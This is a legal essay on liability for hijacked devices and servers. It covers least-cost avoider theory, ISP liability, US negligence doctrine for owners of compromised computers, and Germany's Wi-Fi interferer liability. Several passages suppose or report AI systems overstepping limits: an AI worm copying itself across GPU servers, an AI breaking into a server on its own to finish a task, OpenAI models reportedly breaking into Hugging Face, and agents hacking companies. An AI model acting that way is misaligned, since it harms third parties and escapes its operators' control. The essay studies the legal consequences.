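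Only household owners can unplug the device, but they usually have no reason to think they should. They may also have very little time to change a factory password, since Krebs estimates that Mirai would take over a typical camera still using one about three minutes after the owner connected it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, found that over 87 percent of devices infected by botnets of this kind were on broadband networks. They concluded that cleanup would fall mainly to consumers and their providers, but cleanup happens after the takeover that Buterin wants to prevent.

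A cloud company that owns GPU servers, by contrast, chooses the software, watches its own network and employs people who can recognize an intrusion. No maker or internet provider could secure the servers as well from outside. The owner of a GPU server is therefore probably the least-cost avoider, or at least shares that role with the tenants who rent the machine. A model has to run on such hardware to spread as the Toronto worm did, so the second premise is strongest where the first is also fairly strong.

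Makers can prevent the hijacking of cameras and routers at the lowest cost. Healey and Knake (2018), in *Zero Botnets*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, called for standards that would require a unique password for each device, remove known flaws before production and make updates automatic. A maker can do these things once for a million buyers, and some governments now require part of this by law. A maker can't fix a device after sale if it has no way to receive updates, but this is a poor excuse, because accepting it would reward makers for building cameras that nobody can repair. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, made a similar point about internet providers, warning that courts should distrust defendants who chose the arrangement that left them powerless.

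Retailers cannot repair the products they sell, but there are few of them and they can refuse to stock a product. Healey and Knake point out that Walmart and Amazon already dictate the size and packaging of the goods they sell, and that Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's antivirus software after the American government linked it to Russian spying. Domestic courts can also reach a retailer or importer when the maker is overseas, which makes it useful to hold them liable when the maker cannot or will not pay.

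### The case for internet provider liability

Lichtman and Posner, both then at the University of Chicago, made the most thorough case for holding internet providers liable. They proposed that providers bear some liability when their subscribers spread malicious code, including subscribers whose lax security let somebody else take over their computers. Their reasoning would support Buterin's search for a well-resourced defendant, but it leads to internet providers rather than the defendant he chose.

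Holding one party liable for another's wrong makes sense if the wrongdoers are beyond the law's reach, or if the people involved cannot shift responsibility among themselves by contract. Both conditions seem to hold for computer viruses. Virus writers hide well and could never pay for billions of dollars in losses, and any network of security contracts among internet providers would always be out of date.

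The liable party should also be able to help stop or trace attacks. They argued that a provider can notice a sudden change in a customer's traffic, much as a bank notices a stolen card. It could phone the customer, slow the connection or shut it off, and keep records that help police trace an attack. They admitted they were not experts on the technology, and saw this as a reason to put pressure on the people who are.

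Lichtman and Posner did not want to excuse owners. They noted that careless users, unlike virus writers, are easy to find, and that each could probably afford to pay for his small contribution to the harm. The cost of suing for such small sums protects these users. Lichtman and Posner also wanted businesses and universities to remain liable, because these have money and can discipline their employees and students. Buterin's rule for large owners therefore fits their scheme, with providers covering households.

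The main objection is that providers would overreact. A provider earns little from any one household, so it might drop a customer whose old router could expose it to a lawsuit, even though that customer's presence online benefits shops, friends and many others. Lichtman and Posner replied that restaurants also benefit their neighbours, yet cities still inspect them. They argued that governments should subsidise internet access if higher prices would push some people offline. This is a good answer in principle, but it needs a legislature to enact both the liability and the subsidy.

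The digital-rights group EFF worried more about the customers who stayed, because it expected liable providers to lock down the internet at the expense of subscribers' privacy and freedom. Some remedies in the Chicago proposal, such as recording subscribers' traffic for later use by police, do little to ease that worry. EFF was endorsing *How to regulate the Net?* (Harper, 2005), in which Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that it is simply wrong to hold people responsible for "acts that they did not plan, commit, or participate in".

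If Harper is right, his objection defeats owner liability too, because the owner of a hijacked server did not plan the harm. But his principle seems too broad. People ordinarily accept that a landlord who leaves the street door broken for a year may owe something to a tenant whom a burglar attacks. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) offers a narrower test of fairness, which compares the risks the two parties impose on each other. Two households with similar cameras impose similar risks on each other. A data centre whose neglected servers could host a dangerous AI imposes a much larger risk on its neighbours than they impose on it, so fairness and cost seem to support holding the same owners liable.

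Dourado (2012) argued in *Internet Security without Law* that internet providers already police one another without help from the courts. Networks exchange traffic under agreements that are nearly all informal, and a network can end its agreement with another that tolerates abuse. His best example is McColo, a Californian company that hosted criminals. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs showed the evidence to the two firms that connected McColo to the rest of the internet. One of them cut it off within the hour, and worldwide spam fell by about two thirds.

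The McColo case shows that this kind of discipline can work very quickly against a host that many criminals share, but it works less well when the trouble comes from thousands of ordinary customers. Healey and Knake describe how Robert Coelho, whose company ProxyPipe was under attack by Mirai, complained to a hosting company and then to four of the larger networks that carried the host's traffic, but none of them helped. A fifth network, TeliaSonera, finally disconnected the server directing the botnet, which reduced the attack to a size ProxyPipe could handle. Healey and Knake add that providers profit from selling protection to the victims of such attacks. They suggest allowing each provider a set share of infected devices and making those above it pay a fee or buy credits from cleaner networks.

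Independent copies of an AI would have no central server to disconnect, so internet providers would have to isolate infected customers one connection at a time, as some have done with Mirai. An AI worm would therefore cost providers more to deal with than an ordinary botnet, but they might still be the only party able to act once the copies were running.

Foreign networks limit every version of the proposal. Lichtman and Posner accepted that attackers would move to countries with weak rules, but argued that domestic providers could still inspect traffic from abroad. Much of Mirai ran on devices outside the United States, where an American rule for owners or providers would have had no direct effect. A rule for device makers might have reached further, because a company that has to build a safer camera for the American market may find it simplest to sell the same one everywhere.

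American courts have been reluctant to hold providers liable. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Cox, an internet access provider, was not liable for its customers' file-sharing (Ochoa 2026, *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The case concerned copyright, so it doesn't settle who is liable for malware, but a legislature would probably have to create the duty that Lichtman and Posner wanted.

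### New cameras and old ones

The least-cost avoider can change during a device's life. Suppose a company sells a million cameras, and each would cause an expected $25 of harm to other people if nobody secured it. For $2 million, or $2 per camera, the company can give every camera its own password and supply automatic security updates throughout the support period. An owner would spend half an hour, worth $10, on the equivalent work. A provider would spend $18 to find an insecure camera and talk the customer through fixing it.

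Some years later the support period has ended, but 100,000 of the cameras are still in use. The company has dismissed the engineers who understood the software, and restarting the updates would cost $3 million, or $30 per camera. Each owner can instead replace the camera a little earlier than planned, which costs $15 including the time.

| Who acts | New camera | Camera past its support period |
|---|---|---|
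| Maker | $2 | $30 |
| Owner | $10 | $15 |
| Internet provider | $18 | $18 |
| Expected harm if nobody acts | $25 | $25 |

Making owners of the new cameras responsible would waste $8 per camera, or $8 million in all. For the old cameras, the owner can prevent a hijacking at the lowest cost. Under Hand's test, the maker would not be negligent in refusing to restart updates for them, since the updates would cost more than the harm they would prevent. If more than 200,000 old cameras were still in use, the maker's cost per camera would fall below the owner's $15, and the maker would again be the cheapest party.

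The owner's cost is $15 only if he already knows that the support period is over. If finding out would take another $12 worth of his time, his cost rises to $27. The provider then becomes the cheapest, and acting is no longer worthwhile for the owner. But the maker could tell him for a few cents, by email or with a warning light on the camera. So even when the owner should replace the device, the maker should warn him, as Shavell's point about joint care would lead us to expect.

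Lichtman and Posner accept that it hardly matters whom the law holds liable when the parties can bargain easily and the party at risk of a lawsuit can pay. Under those conditions, liable owners would pay up to $8 more for a secure camera, and makers would build one to earn the extra money. This reasoning fails for cameras because, as the rIoT researchers observed, buyers who cannot see how secure a product is choose on price alone. But a hospital buying five hundred cameras can ask for a security audit and write the maker's duties into the contract. Owner liability might therefore work quite well for large buyers even when the maker should do the security work.

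*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's argument that courts cannot identify the cheaper cost avoider, because technology changes and nobody can measure social cost objectively. He preferred strict liability because it does not require judges to try. The camera example supports his worry, since a few changes to its invented numbers change the answer. Yet strict liability removes only the question of how careful the defendant was. Lawmakers must still decide whether to make the owner or the maker strictly liable, and it is sensible for them to consider which could prevent a hijacking at lower cost, even if they can estimate this only for broad classes of equipment.

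### Card fraud in Britain and America

Banks provide the best-known evidence that security improves when liability falls on a party able to improve it. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared disputes over cash machine withdrawals in the United States and Britain. American banks had to refund the money unless they could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reported that British banks became careless and suffered an epidemic of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud although they spent less on security. In his view, American banks spent more effectively because they bore the losses.

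Anderson compared countries with different banking systems, so he could not isolate the effect of the liability rule. The American result is still hard to explain without that rule, because the obvious alternative explanation is higher spending, and American banks spent less.

The comparison supports liability in general more than Buterin's choice of defendant. A bank runs its own cash-machine network, employs specialists, sees each fraud as a loss in its accounts and can afford the refunds. A cloud company resembles a bank in most of these respects. A household with a hijacked camera is much more like the British cardholder, who bore the loss but could not inspect or repair the system that caused it. Putting the loss on customers weakened British banks' incentive to prevent fraud. Camera makers might likewise do less to secure their products if the law made the camera's owner liable and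 not the maker.

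## Negligence suits against owners of infected computers

Buterin's rule would change little if existing law already made owners pay. In February 2000, after an attacker used other people's computers to knock some of the best-known websites offline, American lawyers began asking whether the owners of those computers were liable. Under this idea, which became known as downstream liability, the owner of a hacked computer would owe damages to third parties attacked through it.

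### The attacks of February 2000

On 7 February 2000, a flood of traffic shut down Yahoo for more than three hours. Over the next two days the attacks spread to eBay, Amazon, CNN and E*Trade, and to Buy.com on the day it first sold shares to the public. *Suing the Insecure* (Henderson and Yarbrough, 2002) reports that law enforcement authorities put the damage as high as $1.7 billion, while *More Is Different* (Heverly, *Florida State University Law Review*, 2020) gives a total just above $2 million. The attacker was a fifteen-year-old from a Montreal suburb who called himself Mafiaboy and liked to hijack university computers, which were often insecure and idle. He was sentenced to eight months in juvenile detention and had to give $250 to charity.

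The universities could have paid for the damage, which was beyond Mafiaboy's means by any estimate. Within days of the attacks, Devost (2000), in *Distributed Denial of Service Attacks Raise Liability Questions*, told executives to worry less about being the next victim and more about having unknowingly taken part. He asked whether an owner had been diligent if the attacker got in through a flaw that the vendor had patched ten months earlier. In March a security expert named Brill predicted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting some teeth in cybersecurity* that it was "just a matter of time" before victims pursued the sites that had hosted an attack. Sobol (2000), in *Lawyers Forsee Denial Of Service Suits*, a message to other network operators, supported punishing people who refused to secure their servers but doubted that the lawyers understood the issues.

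Bourque and Bell, in *Dealing with Liability Risks to Owners of Computers* (2000), found no reported case as of July 2000, though they thought somebody would eventually sue. Two years later, Henderson and Yarbrough still expected lawsuits soon. They attributed the delay partly to the victims' own interests, because a company that won such a case would help create a rule that others could use against it after its next break-in.

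### A threat and a restraining order

Bourque and Bell thought a dispute between Nike and FirstNET, a British internet company, might become the first case. In June 2000 protesters hijacked the address nike.com and redirected its visitors to a protest site on FirstNET's servers. FirstNET complained that the extra traffic slowed its other customers' sites, and said it was preparing to sue Nike in Scotland for letting the hijacking happen. Nike replied that it had already asked the company administering its address to take more precautions. When Bourque and Bell described the dispute, FirstNET had only threatened to sue, and nobody had attacked FirstNET through a Nike computer.

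C.I. Host, a Texas web-hosting company with 90,000 customers, sued after a flood of traffic hit it on 1 February 2001. It alleged that the defendants had attacked it or allowed someone else to do so, while they said a hacker had victimised them too. According to a press report quoted in TaoSecurity's *Holding Owners of Compromised Computers Responsible* (2003), a judge shut down three of the web servers involved until their owners could prove they had fixed the flaws. The case never reached trial, but the order gave the owners a strong reason to secure their servers even though nobody had proved negligence or won damages. Devost, who favoured diligence as a standard, wrote in 2002 that judges' power to shut down whole systems made him a little nervous.

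Neither dispute produced a ruling on whether owners must pay, and no later case seems to have done so. Heverly discusses duty, economic loss and causation but cites no decision that made an owner compensate someone attacked through the owner's machine. Courts may have approved settlements that nobody reported, but a precedent would probably have attracted attention. The lack of one doesn't show that owners are safe from liability, because victims may have found it too expensive to identify the owners.

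An invented case shows where a negligence claim would be strong or weak. A firm of twelve architects runs its own server and has ignored a free patch for ten months. A hacker breaks in through the unpatched flaw, then uses the server and 400 other machines to flood an online ticket seller with traffic. The seller is offline for six hours and loses $300,000 in sales. Because the firm has a fast connection, its server supplies 3 percent of the traffic. The seller cannot find the hacker, so it sues the firm.

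### Duty to a stranger

The architects would first argue that they owed no duty to a company they had never dealt with. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway staff helping a passenger onto a moving train caused him to drop a package of fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which injured a woman standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway had not been negligent towards her, because a duty of care is owed to people who might foreseeably be harmed, not to the whole world. Bourque and Bell expected owners to argue that a duty to a flooded website would amount to a duty to everyone online. The victim could reply that after so much publicity any owner could foresee such an attack.

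The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, could support either side. People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe a duty of care, but people who did not create the risk have no duty to protect others from it, with a few exceptions. If connecting a poorly secured server to the internet counts as conduct that created a risk, the architects ordinarily owed a duty. If their only fault was failing to stop a criminal, they probably did not, since Heverly finds that none of the exceptions clearly fits.

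Henderson and Yarbrough compare the owner to someone who ignores a recall notice and keeps driving a dangerous car. Heverly answers that a hijacked computer works normally for its owner and harms nobody until the attacker uses it. For the comparison to hold, he says, the attacker would have to be hiding under the car and throwing rocks at people. His reply is convincing for an owner who doesn't know anything is wrong, but much less so for one who has been warned. Heverly cites *Kubert v. Best* (2013), in which a New Jersey court said that someone who sends a text message can be liable for a crash, but only if they knew or had special reason to know that the recipient would read it while driving. If an internet provider had told the architects that their server was infected, the ticket seller could make a similar argument.

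Chandler's *Liability for Botnet Attacks* (2006) proposes a broader duty. Canadian courts require a "close and direct" relationship between the parties, which she would adapt to the internet by making everyone responsible for the harm that their part of the network may do to the rest. She argues that an insecure network can easily injure people on the other side of the world, whereas a car left with its keys inside rarely can. Her argument describes the danger well, but the duty she proposes is almost exactly the duty to the whole world that Cardozo rejected.

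### Ten months without a patch

Breach is the easiest element for the ticket seller to prove. The patch was free, and Henderson and Yarbrough cite an estimate that up-to-date software could prevent more than 99 percent of internet attacks. They would expect even a home user with a cable modem to install patches and perhaps buy a firewall, which cost about $40 at the time, and they would expect considerably more of a university.

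The architects might say that most small firms are just as slow. A court could treat that custom as evidence of reasonable care but would not be bound by it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new precautions. A better argument is that patching has drawbacks besides its price. Chandler notes that patches sometimes contain new flaws, and that some worms spread before any update can stop them. These points would help a firm that was two weeks behind, but a ten-month delay is hard to defend.

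If the firm had been a clinic or a bank, the ticket seller could also have pointed to federal security rules. Henderson and Yarbrough think that breaking those rules would not by itself prove negligence towards the owner of a flooded website, because Congress wrote them to protect people whose records the clinic or bank holds. But a jury might use the rules to help decide what security was affordable.

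The architects could also argue that the ticket seller was partly at fault. In *Computer Tool & Engineering v. Northern States Power* (1990), a Minnesota appeals court let a jury reduce a company's damages because it had not bought inexpensive protection against power surges. Bourque and Bell thought owners of hijacked computers could use this argument against poorly prepared victims. Chandler doubted it would work, because protection against DDoS attacks cost about $12,000 a month and might not stop every attack.

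### Whether three percent is a cause

The ordinary test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The architects seem to escape liability under this test, because the other 97 percent of the traffic would probably have taken the ticket seller offline anyway. They could also argue that the hacker had plenty of other servers to choose from. Henderson and Yarbrough reject that excuse, since it would clear an owner merely because many others were equally careless.

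Courts have relaxed the ordinary test of causation when several causes combine. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the railway carelessly started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. The railway argued that the other fire would have done the damage anyway. The court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

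The architects could distinguish the case because one fire was enough to destroy the property, whereas one server could not have taken the website down. But if that were a complete defence, all 401 owners could use it and none of them would have caused the outage. The Third Restatement avoids this result with an example in which three people lean on a parked car and push it over an edge. Each counts as a cause, even though any two of them would have been enough.

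The Restatement also excludes trivial contributions, so the case would depend on whether 3 percent is trivial. Heverly mentions 5, 10 and 20 percent as possible thresholds without choosing one. The architects would not be liable under any of these, though a court might set a lower one. A hijacked camera's contribution would be much more clearly trivial, since each of the 24,000 devices that attacked Krebs's website supplied, on average, about 0.004 percent of the traffic. Heverly adds that a weak computer could still matter in an attack on a small website, but the damages would then be small too.

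### The hacker's choice

The architects' oldest defence is the intervening act. A defendant may escape liability if a third party's deliberate act came between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a man threw a match that ignited leaked gasoline. The Kentucky court held that the company responsible for the leak would escape liability if he had acted deliberately, but not if he had merely been careless. The architects could rely on this rule because the hacker flooded the ticket seller deliberately.

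Modern courts are more willing to keep a careless defendant liable when the crime was foreseeable, although they have disagreed about drivers who leave their keys in the car. The legal scholar Robert Rabin calls such claims "enabling torts". Henderson and Yarbrough argue that the hacker's crime should not excuse an owner who could foresee it, especially if someone had hacked the same system before. The Restatement also accepts that people can be careless by making it possible for others to do wrong. But its examples, as Heverly points out, involve people who knowingly hand something over, such as a car they lend to a friend, whereas the architects did not know that someone else was using their server.

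De Villiers (2005), in *Free Radicals in Cyberspace*, discusses Code Red, a worm that spread through a common security flaw in 2001 and tried to flood the White House website. "Free radicals" is the legal scholar Mark Grady's term for people whom the threat of damages does not deter, such as young children and anonymous criminals. If their predictable acts always ended the liability of the negligent parties who made the harm possible, nobody would have a legal reason to prevent it. This is a strong argument for keeping those parties liable if the purpose of tort law is deterrence. It is weaker if the purpose is to make people answer for their own wrongs, because a victim's loss is mostly the hacker's doing.

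*Distributed Denial of Service*, also by de Villiers, describes the doctrines for allocating liability in such attacks as well established. Heverly thinks predicting how they would apply is "uncertain at best and a complete guess at worst". Since there seem to be no rulings against owners, Heverly's view looks closer to the truth.

### Lost sales and undamaged servers

Pure economic loss is financial harm that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Courts generally refuse to award damages for it in negligence cases because they fear too many claims, without any clear limit. After the ticket seller's outage, for example, theatres, musicians and nearby restaurants could all say that they lost business too. Chandler adds that courts don't want to upset the way contracts divide losses.

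The ticket seller could try to show that the attack did physical harm. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California stopped a company from running automated searches of eBay's site, partly because eBay's servers could not cope if others did the same. Heverly therefore expects courts to treat a successful flood as physical harm. But eBay sued the company that sent the searches, for interfering with its property. A court might not find property damage in a negligence suit against the owner of a hijacked server, particularly if the victim's equipment worked perfectly once the traffic stopped.

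Chandler accepts that the loss is probably economic and looks for an exception. In *Union Oil v. Oppen*, fishermen recovered profits lost to an oil spill. The damaged sea had no owner who could sue, and the oil companies were best placed to prevent the spill. Chandler argues that the internet has become a similar public resource. Her comparison fits the internet providers she wants to hold liable better than it fits the architects, who were not obviously in the best position to prevent the attack.

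This obstacle matters less to Buterin's proposal than to ordinary DDoS claims. If an AI used the architects' server to cut off a hospital's electricity and patients died, their families would sue over physical harm. A week without card payments could also be a catastrophe, but most losses would be economic, so a court that followed the general rule would dismiss most claims.

### Small owners and large ones

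Chandler would prefer that owners like the architects not be sued, because she thinks pursuing users one by one is inefficient and many of them live in other countries. She would make internet providers liable in negligence if they did not take reasonable steps against botnets, and in earlier work she proposed the same for companies that sell unreasonably insecure software. She recognises that giving providers more control is risky. During a labour dispute, one Canadian provider blocked its subscribers from a website run by its employees' union. She therefore prefers tools that detect and slow outgoing attacks to more intrusive ones.

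Heverly considers it reasonable to focus on providers, but he would base liability on how much computing and network power the hijacked system contributed to the attack rather than on the type of business. He borrows the idea of "communities of interest" from areas such as election law, where officials use it to keep people with shared concerns in the same voting district. He would impose a duty of care on owners with a lot of this power, who usually make money from being online and can afford security. Owners with very little would have a duty only if their machines played a significant part in the damage. For those in between, judges would rely on other doctrines, such as proximate cause, which limits liability for remote consequences.

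Heverly prefers to excuse small owners at the duty stage because a judge decides whether a duty exists and can dismiss the case early. If the case depended on whether a household had taken reasonable care, the household might have to pay for a trial. He would also leave some victims without full compensation, so that websites keep improving their own defences. The architects would probably fall in the middle group, for which his scheme gives the least guidance.

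His test works fairly well for an AI that needs somewhere to run, because it would put the duty on the owners of GPU servers, but it works badly for a machine like the hospital's billing computer, which is valuable for the other systems it can reach. A court would have to consider such a machine's connections as well as its computing power.

### When the intruder is an AI

Suppose an AI, rather than a human hacker, broke into the architects' server without anyone telling it to, and flooded the ticket seller's website because that helped it complete some other task. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in a similar way, to get information they needed for a task. The patch, the traffic and the lost sales are the same as before, but the architects may no longer have the defence of an intervening act.

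H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) gives the classic account of that defence, in which a free, deliberate and informed human choice breaks the chain of causation. An AI's act may not qualify as such a choice. A court might treat the AI more like a storm or a runaway machine, which doesn't excuse a careless defendant who should have expected it. The architects would then be in the position of the company in *Watson* if the man had dropped his match by accident. They would be more likely to be held liable for a rogue AI's attack than for the same attack by a criminal using the same flaw.

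That result seems strange, because the architects were equally careless in both cases. The deterrence argument partly supports it, since an AI has no money to lose and no reason to fear a lawsuit. But the same argument would also keep the architects liable for a human hacker's attack, so it is a better reason to remove the distinction than to keep it. A court could also remove the distinction by treating the AI like a human hacker, because an AI that chooses targets and hides its tracks resembles a burglar much more than a storm. The architects' liability would then depend in both cases on whether the attack was foreseeable.

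The result would also depend on who was behind the AI. If a criminal had directed it, the architects could cite his deliberate choice as a defense, as they could with any other hacking tool. If a developer had carelessly let it escape, that would probably not excuse the architects, and the ticket seller could sue both them and the developer.

So far the public debate has been about developers. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (September 2026) quotes Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who compares a developer to someone who owned a tiger and didn't lock its cage. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could act against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, is more doubtful, because the main American hacking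 law refers to people who act "knowingly" or "intentionally" and he thinks it would be hard to attribute an AI agent's intentions to the company that made it.

Raj's argument may help developers avoid prosecution, but it would hurt the architects in a civil case. If no human intended the attack, they can't argue that a human's deliberate choice caused it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that AI companies are asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposes. If Congress exempted developers but left the law for owners unchanged, the architects could be the only people the ticket seller could sue.

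The architects could still argue that nobody would have foreseen an AI attacking on its own. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unprecedented". This defence gets weaker with each incident that companies disclose, and it may be irrelevant, because anyone who leaves a server unpatched for ten months should expect an intruder to misuse it, whether or not the intruder is human.

Owners have a better argument when the harm is of a very different kind. The Restatement limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the defendant's conduct negligent. A flooded website is clearly that kind of harm. If the AI had used the architects' server to help design a virus that killed thousands of people, a court might well decide that this was too remote from a missing software patch. Ordinary negligence law could therefore excuse owners in some of the catastrophes that worry Buterin most,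 unless a statute made them liable anyway. The owner of a GPU server would find this defence harder to use, because researchers have publicly shown that an AI can run copies of itself on such machines.

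## Germany's liability for open Wi-Fi and its abolition

American courts seem never to have made the owner of a hijacked computer pay for an attack on someone else. German courts came closer, for years holding the owners of Wi-Fi networks responsible when strangers used the connection to share music or games illegally. Parliament abolished most of this liability in 2017, after critics had blamed it for Germany's shortage of public hotspots.

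### An order to stop

The doctrine is called interferer liability (*Störerhaftung*), and Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) restated it in *Dead Island* (2018). A court can order a person to stop if they willingly helped to cause a violation of someone else's right, even if they neither committed the violation nor took part in it. Because that condition alone would cover far too many people, the person must also have failed to take a precaution that a court could reasonably expect of them.

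An interferer does not owe damages for the infringement, but he has to stop contributing to it and risks a fine if he ignores an order to do so. Rights holders began with a warning letter, in which a lawyer described the infringement and demanded a signed promise, backed by a penalty, that it would not happen again. If the warning was justified, the recipient owed the cost of the letter. In *Dead Island*, a case about the computer game of that name, the cost was €651.80. The lower court calculated it from the value it assigned to the dispute, €10,000, and not from the number of copies downloaded.

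A stranger on an open Wi-Fi network uses the owner's connection from his own laptop without hijacking the router, which still does what the owner set it up to do. In a café, the owner has invited him. The owner of a hijacked camera invited nobody and no longer controls the device, yet Buterin's rule would treat him more harshly than German law treated the Wi-Fi owner, because he would owe damages. Interferer liability also protects only rights that hold against everyone, such as copyright, so it might not help a website that lost sales because of a flood of traffic.

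### A song shared during a holiday

In the leading case on private networks, a man left his router on while he was on holiday, and an unknown person used it to offer an illegal copy of the song *Sommer unseres Lebens* on a file-sharing platform (Künzel 2010, *Third party pirates*). The company that marketed the rights sought damages, an order to stop and the cost of its warning letter (Schweda 2010, *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable*). On 12 May 2010 the BGH granted the order but no damages.

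The man's network was not open, but he had kept the manufacturer's password. The legal bulletin IRIS reports that the BGH considered the network's protection otherwise adequate for September 2006, when the stranger used it. The court regarded a personal and sufficiently secure password as a minimum standard for private computer use. This makes the case closer to a hijacking than the usual disputes over open networks are, since Mirai also got into cameras through unchanged factory passwords ten years later.

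The owner was liable although nothing had suggested that anyone was misusing his connection. A household had to secure its network from the day it switched the router on, whether or not anyone there understood the risk. In a 2006 case recorded by Medien Internet und Recht, a family told the court that they had first learned from a prosecutor's letter that strangers could use an unprotected network, and that they had then set a password immediately. If that is true, a letter without a bill would have been enough to make them secure their network.

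The BGH later explained that a household had to use the encryption standard that was current when it bought the router and a long, secure password of its own, but didn't have to keep up with later standards. That rule is sensible for people who buy a router and forget about it, but it would be too weak for hijacked devices, because many of the flaws that attackers use are discovered after the sale.

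### Mc Fadden's shop

Tobias Mc Fadden ran a shop selling lighting and sound systems, and provided free, open Wi-Fi to draw attention to his goods. In 2010 somebody used it to offer a piece of music unlawfully. A Munich court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether European law protected him. In *Tobias Mc Fadden v Sony Music Entertainment Germany GmbH* (2016), the CJEU held that he was not liable for his users' infringements, so Sony could not claim damages from him. But a national court could still order him to protect the network with a password, and he might have to pay the costs of the warning and of the proceedings.

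The CJEU required users to reveal their identity to obtain the password, so that they could not act anonymously. A password printed on the menu would therefore not satisfy such an order. Eastham, in *McFadden*, a comment for a British society of technology lawyers, replied that the judges had evidently "never worked in a busy shop", since customers planning illegal downloads might lie and the shopkeeper would have to check their ID. His complaint seems fair, because a shop that offers free Wi-Fi to attract passers-by gains little from it if they must first register.

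### The reforms of 2016 and 2017

The German government had already tried to help people like Mc Fadden. Its first bill would have freed Wi-Fi operators from interferer liability only if they met certain duties of care, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2016), a committee report. Parliament dropped that condition, and the version in force from 27 July 2016 gave anyone who shares a Wi-Fi connection the same protection as a large internet provider.

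Critics noticed that the amendment did not mention orders to stop, which were the basis for the warning letters. *Bedeutung und Entwicklungsperspektiven von öffentlichen WLAN-Netzen in Deutschland* (Queder, Angenendt and Wernick, 2017), a study for the telecommunications institute WIK, reports that the opposition politician Petra Sitte wanted parliament to exclude such orders explicitly. The government replied that protecting Wi-Fi operators could not take priority over protecting intellectual property. Seven weeks after the amendment took effect, the Mc Fadden ruling confirmed that European law still allowed the orders.

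A second amendment, in force from 13 October 2017, ruled out damages, orders to stop and the costs of pursuing either. In return, rights holders can require the operator to block, for example, particular websites or the router ports that file-sharing programs use. They can do so only if they have no other way to remedy the infringement and the block is reasonable and proportionate.

The *Dead Island* case tested the new law. The defendant ran five public Wi-Fi hotspots and two exit nodes for Tor, a network that hides its users' identity by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. In January 2013, somebody used his connection to offer the video game *Dead Island* for download. He had received two warning letters about file sharing in 2011, and he received a third in March 2013.

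The BGH made the Wi-Fi operator pay for the third letter because the old law still applied when the publisher sent it. If he had offered the Wi-Fi privately, he should have set a password from the start. If he had offered it as a business, he had to set one only after somebody told him about an infringement, because an earlier duty would have burdened his business too heavily. He had already received two warnings, so he was liable either way, even though he had told users that illegal use was unwelcome.

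This timing rule put the heavier duty on households, whereas Buterin and many American writers on hijacked computers would expect more from large owners. The BGH reasoned that a household has no business model that a duty could endanger. This makes sense for a duty to set a password, which takes five minutes, but much less sense for a duty to monitor a network, which a business can do and a household usually cannot.

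Because the publisher could no longer obtain an order to stop, the BGH sent that part of the case back so that the publisher could ask for blocking measures instead. The court found the reform compatible with European law because rights holders could still seek blocking measures against intermediaries, and it extended this claim to wired connections and Tor nodes. The 2017 law bars public authorities from requiring Wi-Fi operators to set a password or close the service permanently, but the BGH held that courts may still order a password and, in extreme cases, a complete shutdown. When only a few minor infringements are likely, the interests of the operator and the other users can outweigh those of the rights holder.

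The EU's Digital Services Act now provides the main protection. *Haftung für rechtswidriges Verhalten Dritter im Internet* (2024), guidance from Germany's research network DFN, says that owners can usually rely on Article 4 of the Act when others misuse their Wi-Fi. According to the guidance, courts will probably apply the article mainly to damages, so injunctions may still be possible. A guide for holiday hosts by the German tourism association DTV (2024) says that hosts are not liable for their guests' file sharing and need not pay for warning letters. It adds that a rights holder may accuse the host of having shared the file himself, and recommends logging guests' access separately. In *Bastei Lübbe GmbH & Co. KG / Michael Strotzer* (2018), the CJEU made this risk harder to avoid by holding that a subscriber cannot escape liability merely by naming a relative who also had access.

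### Fewer open networks

In 2014 Germany had about a million public hotspots, but only 15,000 of them let people connect without registering or identifying themselves, according to the internet industry association eco (2014). That is just under two for every 10,000 inhabitants. The German economics ministry put the rate at 37 in South Korea, 29 in the United Kingdom and 10 in Sweden.

These comparisons depend heavily on what counts as a hotspot. Hotsplots (2015), a hotspot operator, told parliament that Germany had about 1.5 million, or 187 per 10,000 people, and compared well with other countries even without Vodafone's million, which were not open to everybody. Hotsplots had a commercial interest, but Queder and colleagues also found that the main counts were not comparable. At the end of 2016, one source counted 4.8 million hotspots and another counted 46,009.

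Queder and colleagues offer a second explanation for the differences between countries, which is that some telecoms companies use their customers' home routers to provide a separate network for other customers. This was the case for 66.5 percent of fixed lines in France and 15 percent in Germany, so companies' strategies matter as well as the law. Interferer liability probably explains the lack of open Wi-Fi in German cafés better than the total number of hotspots.

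Queder and colleagues assumed that very few café and shop owners shared their own connection with customers, because the owners could not judge the legal risk. Owners who gave out a password only on request still risked liability, since the rights holder could learn from the internet provider whose connection it was, but not which customer had used it. Most owners therefore offered no Wi-Fi or paid a company to run it for them.

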